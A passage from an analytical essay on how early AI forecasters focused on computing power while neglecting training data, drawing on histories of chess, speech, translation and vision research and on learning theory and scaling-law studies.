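In an August 2000 postscript, Bostrom wrote that hardware was progressing somewhat faster than he had expected, and that software progress was harder to quantify. His remark was about software rather than data, but it shows that he judged whether AI was on schedule mainly by hardware, the input he could measure.

Eighteen years later OpenAI made the same choice and explained why. *AI and Compute* (2018) names the usual three factors: algorithms, data and compute. It says that the first two are difficult to track but that compute is "unusually quantifiable", so it tracks compute. The compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the record back to the perceptron and found that compute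 doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, though the older figures are reliable only to within about a factor of ten.

OpenAI had data counts for many of the systems, because its researchers calculated compute by multiplying the operations per example by the number of examples and the number of epochs. Their workings include 1.2 million images for AlexNet, 12,000 hours of recordings for a speech recogniser and 652 million words for a translation system. Images, hours and words have no common unit, so they cannot go on one graph. The compute for all three runs can be measured in FLOP, which made it possible to compare very different systems.

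This is indirect evidence about the early forecasters, since OpenAI was writing two decades after Bostrom and Moravec, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's charge that Moravec followed computing power because it was the easiest thing to plot. The preference for computing power also lasted. A later forecasting report from Open Philanthropy describes a hypothetical person who has followed only the inputs to AI research since 1956, and gives researcher-years and compute as its two examples of inputs.

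### Garfinkel's reply

Even an exact record of compute doesn't show how much performance each increase produces. OpenAI presented the rapid growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised in 2019), Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the same trend could be evidence against such systems arriving soon. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase produced.

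OpenAI's figures show how large the correction could be. A 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at 3.4 months each. Someone who assumed that compute was still doubling every two years would have counted between two and three doublings in that time. They would have divided the same progress in AI among fewer doublings, and so overestimated how much each one produced by a factor of about seven.

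Garfinkel added that people must have overestimated how long the growth could last, because such a steep rise soon meets financial and physical limits. If compute was a main driver of progress, progress should slow fairly soon, at a point most people would find disappointing. He noted that observers of other fields usually interpret rising inputs this way. In drug development, for example, companies have spent exponentially more on research without discovering drugs any faster.

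Garfinkel allowed that AI might be different. If someone could estimate the computing power that human-level AI needs, show that computers would reach it before growth stalled, and show that reaching it would be nearly enough, then faster growth would bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. This argument relies on the brain comparison, and Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. He also noted that OpenAI's trend covers only the best-funded projects, so it may be of little use for forecasting if progress depends on the computing power a typical good researcher can afford.

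Garfinkel's point about returns is sound regardless of what happened later. The idea of an early slowdown is harder to defend, because Alexander found that AI kept improving after 2020 mainly through more compute. Garfinkel adopted OpenAI's assumption that compute was a main driver of progress and did not discuss data separately. If datasets also grew between 2012 and 2017, some of the progress came from them, and the return on compute alone was even lower than his pessimistic reading implies.

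### Turing's child machine

Some early forecasters did consider experience. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in a typed conversation well enough that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the two apart. He based the forecast on storage rather than speed. He estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and thought 10⁹ would be enough for the conversation.

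Turing then asked how anyone would fill that storage. He estimated he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the teaching would take about as much work as educating a human child.

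This is an estimate of the experience a machine would need, made a quarter of a century before Moravec's first essay on computing power. It also suggests why experience had so little effect on the forecast dates even when a forecaster considered it. If a machine learns as efficiently as a child, its education takes a couple of decades at most, and engineers can then copy the result into other machines. Bostrom likewise expected machines to learn "in the same way a child does", and noted that a new system could take over the skills of an earlier one without repeating its training. Under that assumption, the experience needed is modest and has to be acquired only once. By the forum essay's estimate, however, AlphaStar imitated a thousand to ten thousand times as much play as a person needs to reach a similar level.

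### Legg's forecast

Legg is a more striking exception, if his memory is right. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), he told Dwarkesh Patel that his forecast of human-level AI for about 2028 dated from around 2001, when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the idea that computing power and the world's stock of data would both keep growing exponentially for decades.

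From these he reasoned that algorithms able to use more compute and data would become steadily more valuable, giving researchers a strong incentive to find them. Better algorithms would in turn make compute and data more valuable and attract further investment. He also expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. If he did reason this way in 2001, he was treating data as a quantity with its own growth rate and threshold, which the brain comparisons of the 1990s left out.

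Records from the time confirm the date of the forecast much better than the reasoning behind it. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his distribution, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that he had predicted 2025 for the past ten years, which puts his first forecast nearer to 1999 than to 2001. He left the forecast unchanged in a December 2011 post, which Patel read out to him. He has told TIME that he made it more than two decades ago, when he was a software engineer who had just read Kurzweil. According to Frontier Voices' *shane legg*, he repeated it in December 2025 for what he now calls "minimal AGI".

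In his 2009 post, Legg argued from hardware and algorithms. He began with a graph of the fastest computers of the previous 50 years, which he extended to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He looked to neuroscience for hints and to new kinds of neural network for the part of the brain he thought hardest to reproduce. He did not mention the growth of data or a lifetime's worth of data.

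A talk Legg gave five weeks earlier follows the same pattern. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (David Wood, 2009) lists the three assumptions behind the talk's final scenario: desktop computers capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, powerful algorithms for a type of neural network called a deep belief network, and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. In the 2011 post, Legg also expected that within eight years there would be an early system that mostly learned to see, move and use language instead of being programmed to. That implies training data, but he didn't say how much.

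These documents do not refute his recollection. The 2009 post was an annual review, so Legg may have written about what he had learned that year and left out what he took for granted. Still, the only evidence that data was part of his original argument is what he said in 2023, after language models had made the importance of data obvious. The TIME account also comes from Legg, so it does not independently confirm his recollection.

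In the same interview he said that developers could now train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he regarded as a first step towards AGI. He did not say how he was measuring experience. By the rough figures given earlier, Chinchilla was trained on thousands of times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime, but on far less data than reaches a person's eyes.

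## Case histories: chess, robotics, speech, translation and vision

AI researchers working in the decades of the early forecasts often described what had held them back, which varied by field. Chess programs and robots mainly needed more computing power. Speech and translation researchers spent years looking for text, and image recognition researchers had to wait for both computing power and training data.

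### Chess

A chess program can play well by searching ahead. It tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on for several moves, and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. It generates every position it examines from the rules of chess, so it needs no examples from people. But it needs a fast computer, because a typical position allows about 35 moves and each further move of lookahead can multiply the work by that number.

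IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton credits the victory to massive search on special hardware and says learning played no big role. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy.

Chess is the strongest support for the early forecasters' focus on computing power, because chess programs needed little more than faster computers. But few other problems have complete rules and an undisputed winner. Even in Go, where search succeeded about 20 years later, Sutton says that programs also had to learn from games they played against themselves.

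### Robotics

Robot researchers worked with about 1 MIPS until 1990, a limit Moravec had complained about. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes what happened when faster machines arrived.

| Period | Computing power | What research robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 1 MIPS | Cross a 30-metre obstacle course in five hours |
| Early 1990s | 10 MIPS | Make flat maps of corridors while driving through them |
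| Mid-1990s | 100 MIPS | Find their own way around offices, sometimes for days |
| 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | Build dense three-dimensional maps of their surroundings |

This looks like a shortage of compute, since a robot's cameras supply new measurements wherever it goes and these programs needed little training. Better methods helped too. Moravec's laboratory made maps by dividing space into cells and adding up the evidence that each cell was empty or occupied. Three-dimensional maps were a thousand times richer than flat ones and for years seemed to need too much computation. In 1992 the laboratory found shortcuts that reduced the computation a hundredfold, as large a gain as the rise from 10 to 1,000 MIPS.

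Moravec expected that by about 2010 robots with 5,000 MIPS could do almost any simple chore if someone programmed them for it. Personal computers passed that speed well before 2010, but the robots did not appear, so speed cannot have been the only thing missing. He expected a later generation of robots to practise in simulations, and thought that building the simulators would take thousands of programmers and "experience-gathering robots". He did not estimate how much experience those robots would have to gather.

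### Speech recognition

IBM started its speech research in 1972 partly to create demand for computers. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company worried customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and that someone suggested speech recognition would use a lot of it. The group came to call its approach "data-centric".

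An early experiment shows why. The group inherited a system that turned sound into labels by hand-tuned rules and then searched for the sentence that fitted the labels best, using penalties and bonuses that experts had also set by hand. It recognised 35% of the test sentences. The group replaced the penalties and bonuses with probabilities, which a program could estimate from recorded speech. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, give the results:

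| Training sentences | Test sentences recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 77 of 100 |
| 400 | 80 of 100 |
| 600 | 85 of 100 |
| 800 | 82 of 100 |
| 1,070 | 83 of 100 |

Two members of the group spent several weeks choosing the starting values in the first row, but the search with those values was so slow that the group got through only 10 of the 100 test sentences. Training on 200 sentences made the system accurate and fast, so in this case data reduced the computing power needed. Extra data brought no gain beyond 600 sentences, because the sentences came from an artificial grammar that fitted on a single sheet of paper and there was little more to learn.

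The group then removed expert knowledge to see whether training could replace it. Without the rules for how pronunciation varies, the trained system still recognised 75% of the sentences. When the group also removed the pronouncing dictionary and treated each word's spelling as its pronunciation, the system recognised 43%, more than the original hand-tuned system had.

Ordinary English required far more data. The IBM group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in a collection of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000³ = 125 billion such sequences, but a collection of 100 million words can contain at most 100 million of them. If a speaker used a sequence that was not in the collection, its estimated probability was zero and the program was bound to make an error. The group reduced the problem by mixing in the counts for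 pairs of words and single words, but it also needed more text.

In their talk *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013) recalled how they searched for training data. Mercer introduced the list of sources with the remark that "there's no data like more data". Typists copied about a million words of children's books. A former employer of Brown's supplied 20 million words of news reports, and a Braille publisher supplied 60 million words. The largest collection, about 100 million words, was testimony from the US government's antitrust suit against IBM, which hundreds of operators had typed onto punched cards.

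Mercer was speaking 20 years after leaving the field, but he had taken the same position while he worked in it. In 1993, Church and Mercer called the availability of massive amounts of data perhaps the most immediate reason for the revival of statistical methods. A collection of one million words had seemed large ten years earlier, but many laboratories had hundreds of millions by then. Other speech researchers adopted the slogan, and Moore, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, added the question "but when will enough be enough?"

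In 1987 Jelinek, from the IBM group, also went to DARPA, the US military research agency, to explain why the country needed a large public collection of text. The Linguistic Data Consortium grew out of that visit. People who trained systems on data were already treating it as something they had to find, negotiate for and pay for about ten years before Bostrom wrote that cameras and microphones would easily supply an AI's input.

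### Translation

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested using statistics to translate text by computer, but researchers soon gave up the idea on theoretical grounds. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues argue that the real obstacles were weak computers and "the dearth of machine-readable text". By 1990 computers were 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and large collections of machine-readable text were available.

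IBM's translation system, later known as Candide, treated a French sentence F as a rendering of some unknown English sentence E. It looked for the E that gave the largest value of

P(E) × P(F | E),

where P(E) is the probability that someone would write that English sentence, and P(F | E) is the probability that a translator would turn it into F. The group could estimate the first factor from any English text. For the second it needed sentences paired with their translations, which were much scarcer.

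The IBM group found its training text in the Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French and extracted three million pairs of sentences. In the first experiment, the group took the 9,000 most common words of each language and used 40,000 pairs to estimate 81 million translation probabilities, initially treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. The program estimated that "the" usually becomes *le* (probability 0.61) or *la* (0.18). These estimates reflected parliamentary usage and would have been different with other text. For example, the program gave *bravo* as the most likely translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

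The experiment used little more than 1% of the available pairs, which suggests that computing power was then the tighter limit, though the group may have kept a first trial small for other reasons. Its members did not always blame the same shortage. Their 1993 paper, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, describes Weaver's idea as "doomed to computational starvation". In 1988, an anonymous reviewer had rejected an earlier version of the work, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science", a remark that Jelinek reprints.

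A forecaster could not have learned from hardware trends that the Hansard, the record of Canada's parliamentary debates, was available. Brown and Mercer say that their colleague John Cocke heard about it from a stranger on a plane. Computers had made the record easy to copy, but it existed in both English and French because of Canadian law and the work of its translators.

By 2009 researchers had a collection of a trillion words from web pages, a million times the size of collections that had seemed large in the early 1980s. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), who worked at Google, concluded in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* from the experience with speech and translation that memorisation is a good policy for anyone with a lot of training data. A program that has seen a phrase and its translation can look the translation up. In a blog post with the same title, Pereira (2009) urged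 researchers to stop acting as if their goal were to produce extremely elegant theories. Also in 2009, Legg published a forecast that discussed hardware and algorithms but not the growth of data.

### The Bitter Lesson and its limits

Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that build in human knowledge help at first but then stop improving, and that general methods that can use more computation overtake them because computation keeps getting cheaper. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit from computation without limit.

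Sutton counts speech recognition among his examples. In the 1970s DARPA sponsored a competition in which, by his account, statistical methods that did "much more computation" beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Church, Mercer and Jelinek credit the success of the same statistical methods largely to data, which Sutton mentions only in passing, when he refers to the "huge training sets" of later speech systems. Both accounts can be true, because the statistical systems used more computation and more data than their rivals did. The history supports Sutton's claim that general methods beat hand-built knowledge, but it does not show how much of their success came from compute and how much from data.

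A system that learns from text still relies on human knowledge. Candide had no rules of French grammar, but it learned from millions of sentences by professional translators who knew the grammar.

The economist Brad DeLong accepts that Sutton's lesson "keeps winning", but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks which kinds of problem it holds for. The cases here suggest that more compute is nearly enough where rules or a simulator can generate the examples, as in chess and Go, while in translation faster computers help only if people have already translated enough text.

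Sutton also chose his examples after he knew which methods had won. He does not list fields in which researchers used much more compute and gained little, so readers cannot tell from his essay how often the rule fails. The histories that favour data have the same problem, as IBM's hunt for text became famous because it worked.

### Vision

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues built LeNet-1, a neural network with about 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits. By 1998 they had built the larger LeNet-5, which cut the error rate from 1.7% to 0.8%. According to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), such a network would have needed several weeks of training in 1989 and "more data than were available", so the team did not consider it then. In 1998 training took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor, with 10 to 20 passes through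 60,000 images.

A researcher could have waited several weeks for one training run, but waiting would not have supplied the missing images. Training time still mattered, because LeCun and colleagues arrived at the design of LeNet-5 through a series of experiments, each of which needed its own training run. They also explain that the shortages of computing power and data are connected, since faster computers make larger networks practical and larger networks need larger training sets.

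Fourteen years later, AlexNet used the same type of network with far more computing power and training data. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips. Such chips, made for video games, do many multiplications at once. The training data was 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that other researchers had gathered from the web and paid people to label. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

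OpenAI calculated that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At one operation per clock cycle, the processor that trained LeNet-5 would have needed about 80 years to do this. But the December 1997 supercomputer that Bostrom used as the starting point for his forecast performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and at that rate it could have finished in about four days. ImageNet did not appear until 2009, so for more than a decade there was enough computing power to train AlexNet but no suitable collection of images.

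Limited computing power may also have contributed to the delay. Nobody would have lent the world's fastest computer to a group that wanted to label photographs, and the Toronto group needed many trial runs as well as the final one. Both inputs had grown a great deal since LeNet-5, and nobody in 2012 trained the same network with the computing power of 1998, or with only 60,000 photographs, to see how much of the improvement would be lost. The history therefore doesn't show how much each input contributed.

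### Is data "downstream of compute"?

ImageNet depended on the web and digital cameras, and therefore on cheap computing. In May 2026, FutureTech, a research group at MIT, generalized this point in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* The group argues that hardware efficiency, the amount of computation a dollar buys, was the binding constraint on AI for 70 years, and that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute".

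The group points out that many algorithmic ideas came long before anyone could use them. In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon was predicting the next piece of English text from the preceding words. Researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation several times before it came into general use in the 1980s. The group argues that with faster computers, impressive results would have shown sooner which ideas were worth pursuing. As for data, internet-scale text requires an internet, a huge number of users and cheap personal computers. Even scanning old books depends on software that reads print, which is itself a form of AI.

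The group then estimates what it would have cost to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the training compute of a current frontier model, on hardware from three periods. For the two older machines, it divides the cost of construction and electricity by the number of operations each machine could do in its lifetime. For the present, it uses the rental price of H100 chips.

| Hardware | Estimated cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2026 dollars | Fall in cost since the previous machine |
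|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $9 × 10²¹ | |
| Titan, 2012 | $12 billion | about 720 billion-fold |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | $105 million | 114-fold |

The figure for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, is about 70 million times the world's present yearly output, so no budget could have made up for such hardware. MIT FutureTech gives the fall from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold, but the fall calculated from its own dollar figures is about 720 billion-fold, a thousand times less. Using the larger figure, the group says that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment did between 1946 and 2012. With the corrected figure, efficiency grew only about 1.7 times more.

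The investment figures are doubtful too. The group assumes growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2012, which compounds to about 740 million-fold. If spending had grown that much, a training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would now cost $740 billion. The 4.3-fold rate looks more like the growth of training compute, which already includes the gains from cheaper hardware. These doubts don't affect the huge cost on ENIAC, but they make the ratios poor evidence for how much of the later progress came from efficiency rather than money.

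The group also sets aside the need for data before estimating the cost, and it concedes in a note that the hours people would need to write internet-scale text would be "incredibly costly". The estimate therefore shows that compute was out of reach in 1946, but not whether data was too.

A rough calculation can compare the costs of computing power and training data. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, would need about 18 trillion tokens, or 13 trillion words. A typist who works 2,000 hours a year at 60 words a minute produces 7.2 million words a year, so typing the whole collection would take about 1.8 million years of work and cost $90 billion at $50,000 a year. That is almost nothing compared with the price of the computation in 1946, which supports FutureTech's view of the early decades. By 2012, it is more than seven times the cost of the computation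 on Titan.

The $90 billion would pay only for copying the 13 trillion words, which people would first have to write. This weakens the claim that data results from computing power. Cheap computers led people to put their writing online, but a developer who runs short of text cannot get more by buying chips. The supply depends on how many people write, what they write about and whether they let others use it.

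## What learning theory says about needing both inputs

In the case histories, computing power and data usually grew together, so nobody could separate their effects. Mathematicians can fix one input in a formula, let the other grow without limit, and calculate how much error remains. In the standard models, some error is left whichever input they fix.

### How error shrinks with more examples

An opinion poll is the simplest case. A pollster who asks 100 randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question will typically miss the true share by about 5 percentage points. With 400 people the typical error is 2.5 points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. The error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so polling four times as many people halves it.

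A learning system chooses the parameters that do best on its training examples, which differ by chance from the cases it will handle later. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) combines the theory of the resulting error with a limit on computing time. For simple models with N parameters and D distinct examples, it starts from the standard bound that the error from having too few examples is at most a constant times √(N/D). Quadrupling the examples halves this bound. Bottou and Bousquet call the bound pessimistic in many important cases, because the error can fall as fast as 1/D. Halving the error in those cases takes between two and four times as much data.

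### Three sources of error

Even the best possible predictor makes mistakes, since nobody can know the next word of a text for certain. Bottou and Bousquet divide the error beyond that minimum into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

| Part | Cause | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The model is too small or too simple to represent the best predictor | A larger or more suitable model |
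| Estimation error | The training set has too few distinct examples | More distinct examples |
| Optimisation error | Training stopped before it found the best parameters | More training steps |

Suppose an image classifier makes 12 more mistakes per hundred pictures than the best possible one, of which 3 come from approximation, 8 from estimation and 1 from optimisation. Unlimited training time for the same model on the same pictures would remove only the 1 optimisation error. At the 1/√n rate, four times as many pictures would halve the estimation errors to 4, but processing them would take more computing power. The 3 approximation errors would remain until someone built a better model.

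IBM's early speech recogniser stopped improving after 600 training sentences, so it probably had little estimation error left. Its remaining mistakes probably came mostly from the model's design or from ambiguous sounds.

### Compute-limited and data-limited training

A developer chooses the size of the model, the number of examples to use and how precisely to fit them. Bottou and Bousquet limit these choices with a maximum number of examples and a maximum computing time. They call learning small-scale when it is data-limited, meaning the examples run out first, and large-scale when it is compute-limited, meaning the time runs out first. Learning from a very large dataset is therefore still small-scale if there is time to process it thoroughly.

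In data-limited training, the developer can continue until the optimisation error is negligible. The estimation error remains, and a faster computer then helps only if it makes a better model practical. In compute-limited training, the developer has to divide the available time between a larger model, more examples and a closer fit. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) still use this framework in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, linking a shortage of data mainly to estimation error, a limit on model size to approximation error, and a shortage of compute to optimisation error.

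In these terms, forecasting from computing power alone means raising the time limit every year and assuming that the limit on examples never matters. Bottou and Bousquet had some reason to assume this in their own field, writing that virtually every computer generates data, so the volume of data grows with the available computing power. In an interview published by Facebook (2018), Bottou recalled that data had been growing much faster than computing power in the 2000s. That was true of records that computers produce in ordinary use, but not of translated text like the Hansard.

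### Why a cruder training method can win

Ordinary gradient descent goes through the whole training set each time it adjusts the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them after a single randomly chosen example or, in today's language models, after a small batch. Each adjustment is less accurate, and SGD is slow to find the exact parameters that fit the training set best. But those parameters are only an estimate based on a limited sample, so instead of computing them to ten decimal places, the computer can use the time to process more examples.

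Bottou and Bousquet calculated that if estimation error falls at the slow 1/√n rate, halving the excess error takes roughly four times as much computing time with ordinary gradient descent but only twice as much with SGD, ignoring slowly growing factors. They also compared programs that learned from 781,265 documents to recognise one category of text. SVMLight, a standard program, took 23,642 seconds (more than six and a half hours), a faster program took 66 seconds, and SGD took 1.4 seconds. All three had test error rates of 6.02% or 6.03%.

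In another comparison, a more conventional method had one second to train. It did much better with a random 30,000 of the documents than with all of them, because it could not make enough progress on the full set in that time. A developer who is short of compute can therefore get better results by discarding data. SGD reached the same accuracy on the full set in much less time, so a method that uses compute more efficiently also makes a larger dataset worth using.

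The calculation covers only models that are much simpler than neural networks and have a single best setting of the parameters. In the Facebook interview, Bottou said SGD worked even better than the theory had predicted and that the optimisation of deep neural networks was "still full of unsolved mysteries".

### Models with more parameters than examples

The bound √(N/D) is of little use for large neural networks. DeepMind's Gopher had almost as many parameters as training tokens, so N/D is close to one and the bound guarantees almost nothing. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that for some networks used in practice, the classical theory suggests, but does not prove, that learning should be impossible.

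Lavie and colleagues illustrate what happens instead by fitting curves to a few noisy points. As they add parameters, the error on new points falls and then rises, as the classical theory predicts. The error peaks when there are as many parameters as points, then falls again as more parameters are added. This pattern is called double descent. Beyond the peak, many curves pass through every point, and gradient descent started from zero finds one with small parameters. In their example, such a curve follows the broad shape of the data, and its more complicated terms only absorb the noise.

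Making a model larger without adding data therefore does not always make it worse. The model still cannot learn what its examples do not contain, and newer theories try to work out how much it can learn from a given number of examples.

### The dimension of the data

In experiments, a neural network's loss often falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. A larger α means the loss falls faster. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) trace α to the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent ways in which the data varies. Photographs of a statue lit by a single moving lamp may have a million pixels each, but if the lamp can only move vertically and horizontally, the photographs vary in just two ways.

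Sharma and Kaplan picture the data as a d-dimensional surface that the model divides into patches:

1. Dividing the surface into patches half as wide takes 2^d times as many patches, and so about 2^d times as many parameters.
2. Within each patch the model makes a straight-line approximation. Its error is proportional to the square of the patch's width.
3. The usual loss measures grow with the square of that error, so the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the width.
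4. The width is proportional to 1/N^(1/d), which makes the loss proportional to 1/N^(4/d). The exponent α is therefore about 4/d.

| Intrinsic dimension | Predicted exponent | Increase in parameters that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700-fold |

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula with artificial data. A randomly constructed "teacher" network took between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to imitate its outputs. They measured the exponent α from the students' losses and estimated the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained students. The results agreed closely with α = 4/d. The formula also fitted small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but the trends on three other image collections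 were less clear.

The test on language models was much weaker. The models' measured exponent of about 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension of more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The theory allows this because the loss can fall faster than 4/d implies if the data has a simple structure that the model can exploit. But any dimension above 53 would have passed the test, and their method of measuring dimension is unreliable above about 20.

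*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. As the number of examples, D, grows, a new case is likely to lie closer to one the model has already seen, with the typical distance proportional to 1/D^(1/d). The loss of a large enough model should then fall with the number of examples at the same slow rate as it falls with the number of parameters when data is plentiful.

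They also found that when a developer keeps increasing the input that is already plentiful, the loss approaches a floor set by the scarce input. For a fixed model, the gap between the loss and this floor shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of training examples. Suppose a model's loss is 2.4 after a million examples and would be 2.0 with unlimited data. Ten million examples would bring it down to 2.04 and a hundred million to 2.004, but only a larger or better model could get below 2.0. Likewise, enlarging the model on a fixed dataset brings the loss down to a floor that only more data can lower. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds the same pattern in simpler models that can be solved exactly, where one input always limits performance.

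Bahri and colleagues confirmed the 1/D rate on several real datasets, though with models of only about a thousand parameters. For the opposite case, they trained very wide networks on about a hundred examples. Their teacher and student networks again matched 4/d, but the relation was less clear on standard image datasets. When they merged the categories of an image dataset into broader ones, the exponent for data didn't change, but it changed strongly when they added noise to the images. This suggests that the rate of improvement depends more on the input data than on the task.

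### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain the same power laws without reference to dimension. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies at which skills are used follow a power law, the loss does too.

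Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A model that has learned the first n skills still fails when it needs any of the others, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n. Doubling the model's size makes room for twice as many skills, and learning them halves the loss. But the skill at position 2n is only a quarter as common as the one at position n, so the training set must be four times as large to contain as many examples of it. Learning rarer skills therefore requires both a model with room for them and a training set with enough examples of them.

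Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on artificial datasets. They then automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills using its gradients, which show how each prediction would change the parameters. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent, though they call this result tentative.

Other measurements fit these assumptions less well. The assumptions imply that loss should fall more slowly with data than with model size, but Sharma and Kaplan note that in almost all published measurements it falls slightly faster with data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theoretical model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training time. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal, but does not claim that this fully describes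 scaling either.

### What theory has not settled

Researchers do not agree on where the exponents come from. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three competing explanations, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories apply to large language models. In 2026 Lavie and colleagues still called the origin of scaling laws an active area of research. In their view, the leading hypothesis is that the laws reflect the statistical structure of the data. But the exponents also depend on how developers prepare the data and how the network learns, and the power-law form may result from fitting too restrictive a formula.

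These theories predict how loss depends on compute and data, but not how much of each a frontier system needs. Those amounts also depend on constants that researchers have to measure, and a small error in the exponent changes them greatly. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters if the exponent is 0.076, but about 20,000 times as many if it is 0.070. The theories also do not specify how low the loss must be before a system can do a particular job.

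Theory also gives no general rule for how much of one input can replace a given amount of the other. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews problems in which the data contains enough information for a solution but no known efficient algorithm can find it. One is to find a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. Checking every possible group would find even a fairly small hidden group but would take far too long, and faster methods seem to work only when the hidden group is much larger. In many such problems, more data would let a fast method succeed, so data can replace compute and compute can replace data. The review lists as an open question how far additional data or slightly more computing power would change what is achievable.

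Another gap concerns repeated data. In the three-part division, another pass through the same examples can lower the optimisation error but not the estimation error. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) describes the resulting choice for a developer with limited time, between adding new examples and returning to old ones. *Large-Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Bottou, 2010) reports that some refined versions of SGD need only one pass to use a very large dataset efficiently. A second pass would then add little, but the result does not cover large neural networks.

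Theorists cannot say in general whether extra passes over the same data help or harm a neural network. Lavie and colleagues describe cases in which stopping early prevents a model from fitting the noise in its training data. They also describe "grokking", in which a model fits its training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones, then suddenly improves on the new ones after much longer training on the same data.

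## Experiments that vary model size, data and compute

Theory shows that a shortage of data or compute limits a model, but researchers have to measure how quickly performance improves as each increases. They train many models that differ in size, data or compute and compare the results. The first large experiments concentrated on data. Two later studies of language models, the first in 2020, varied all three and disagreed about how much data a developer needs.

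### A billion words

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill studied programs that choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label the correct answers by hand, because the writer of a published text has nearly always used the right word. A researcher can hide the word, let the program guess it and check the guess against the original. At the time, most language researchers trained their programs on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were already online.

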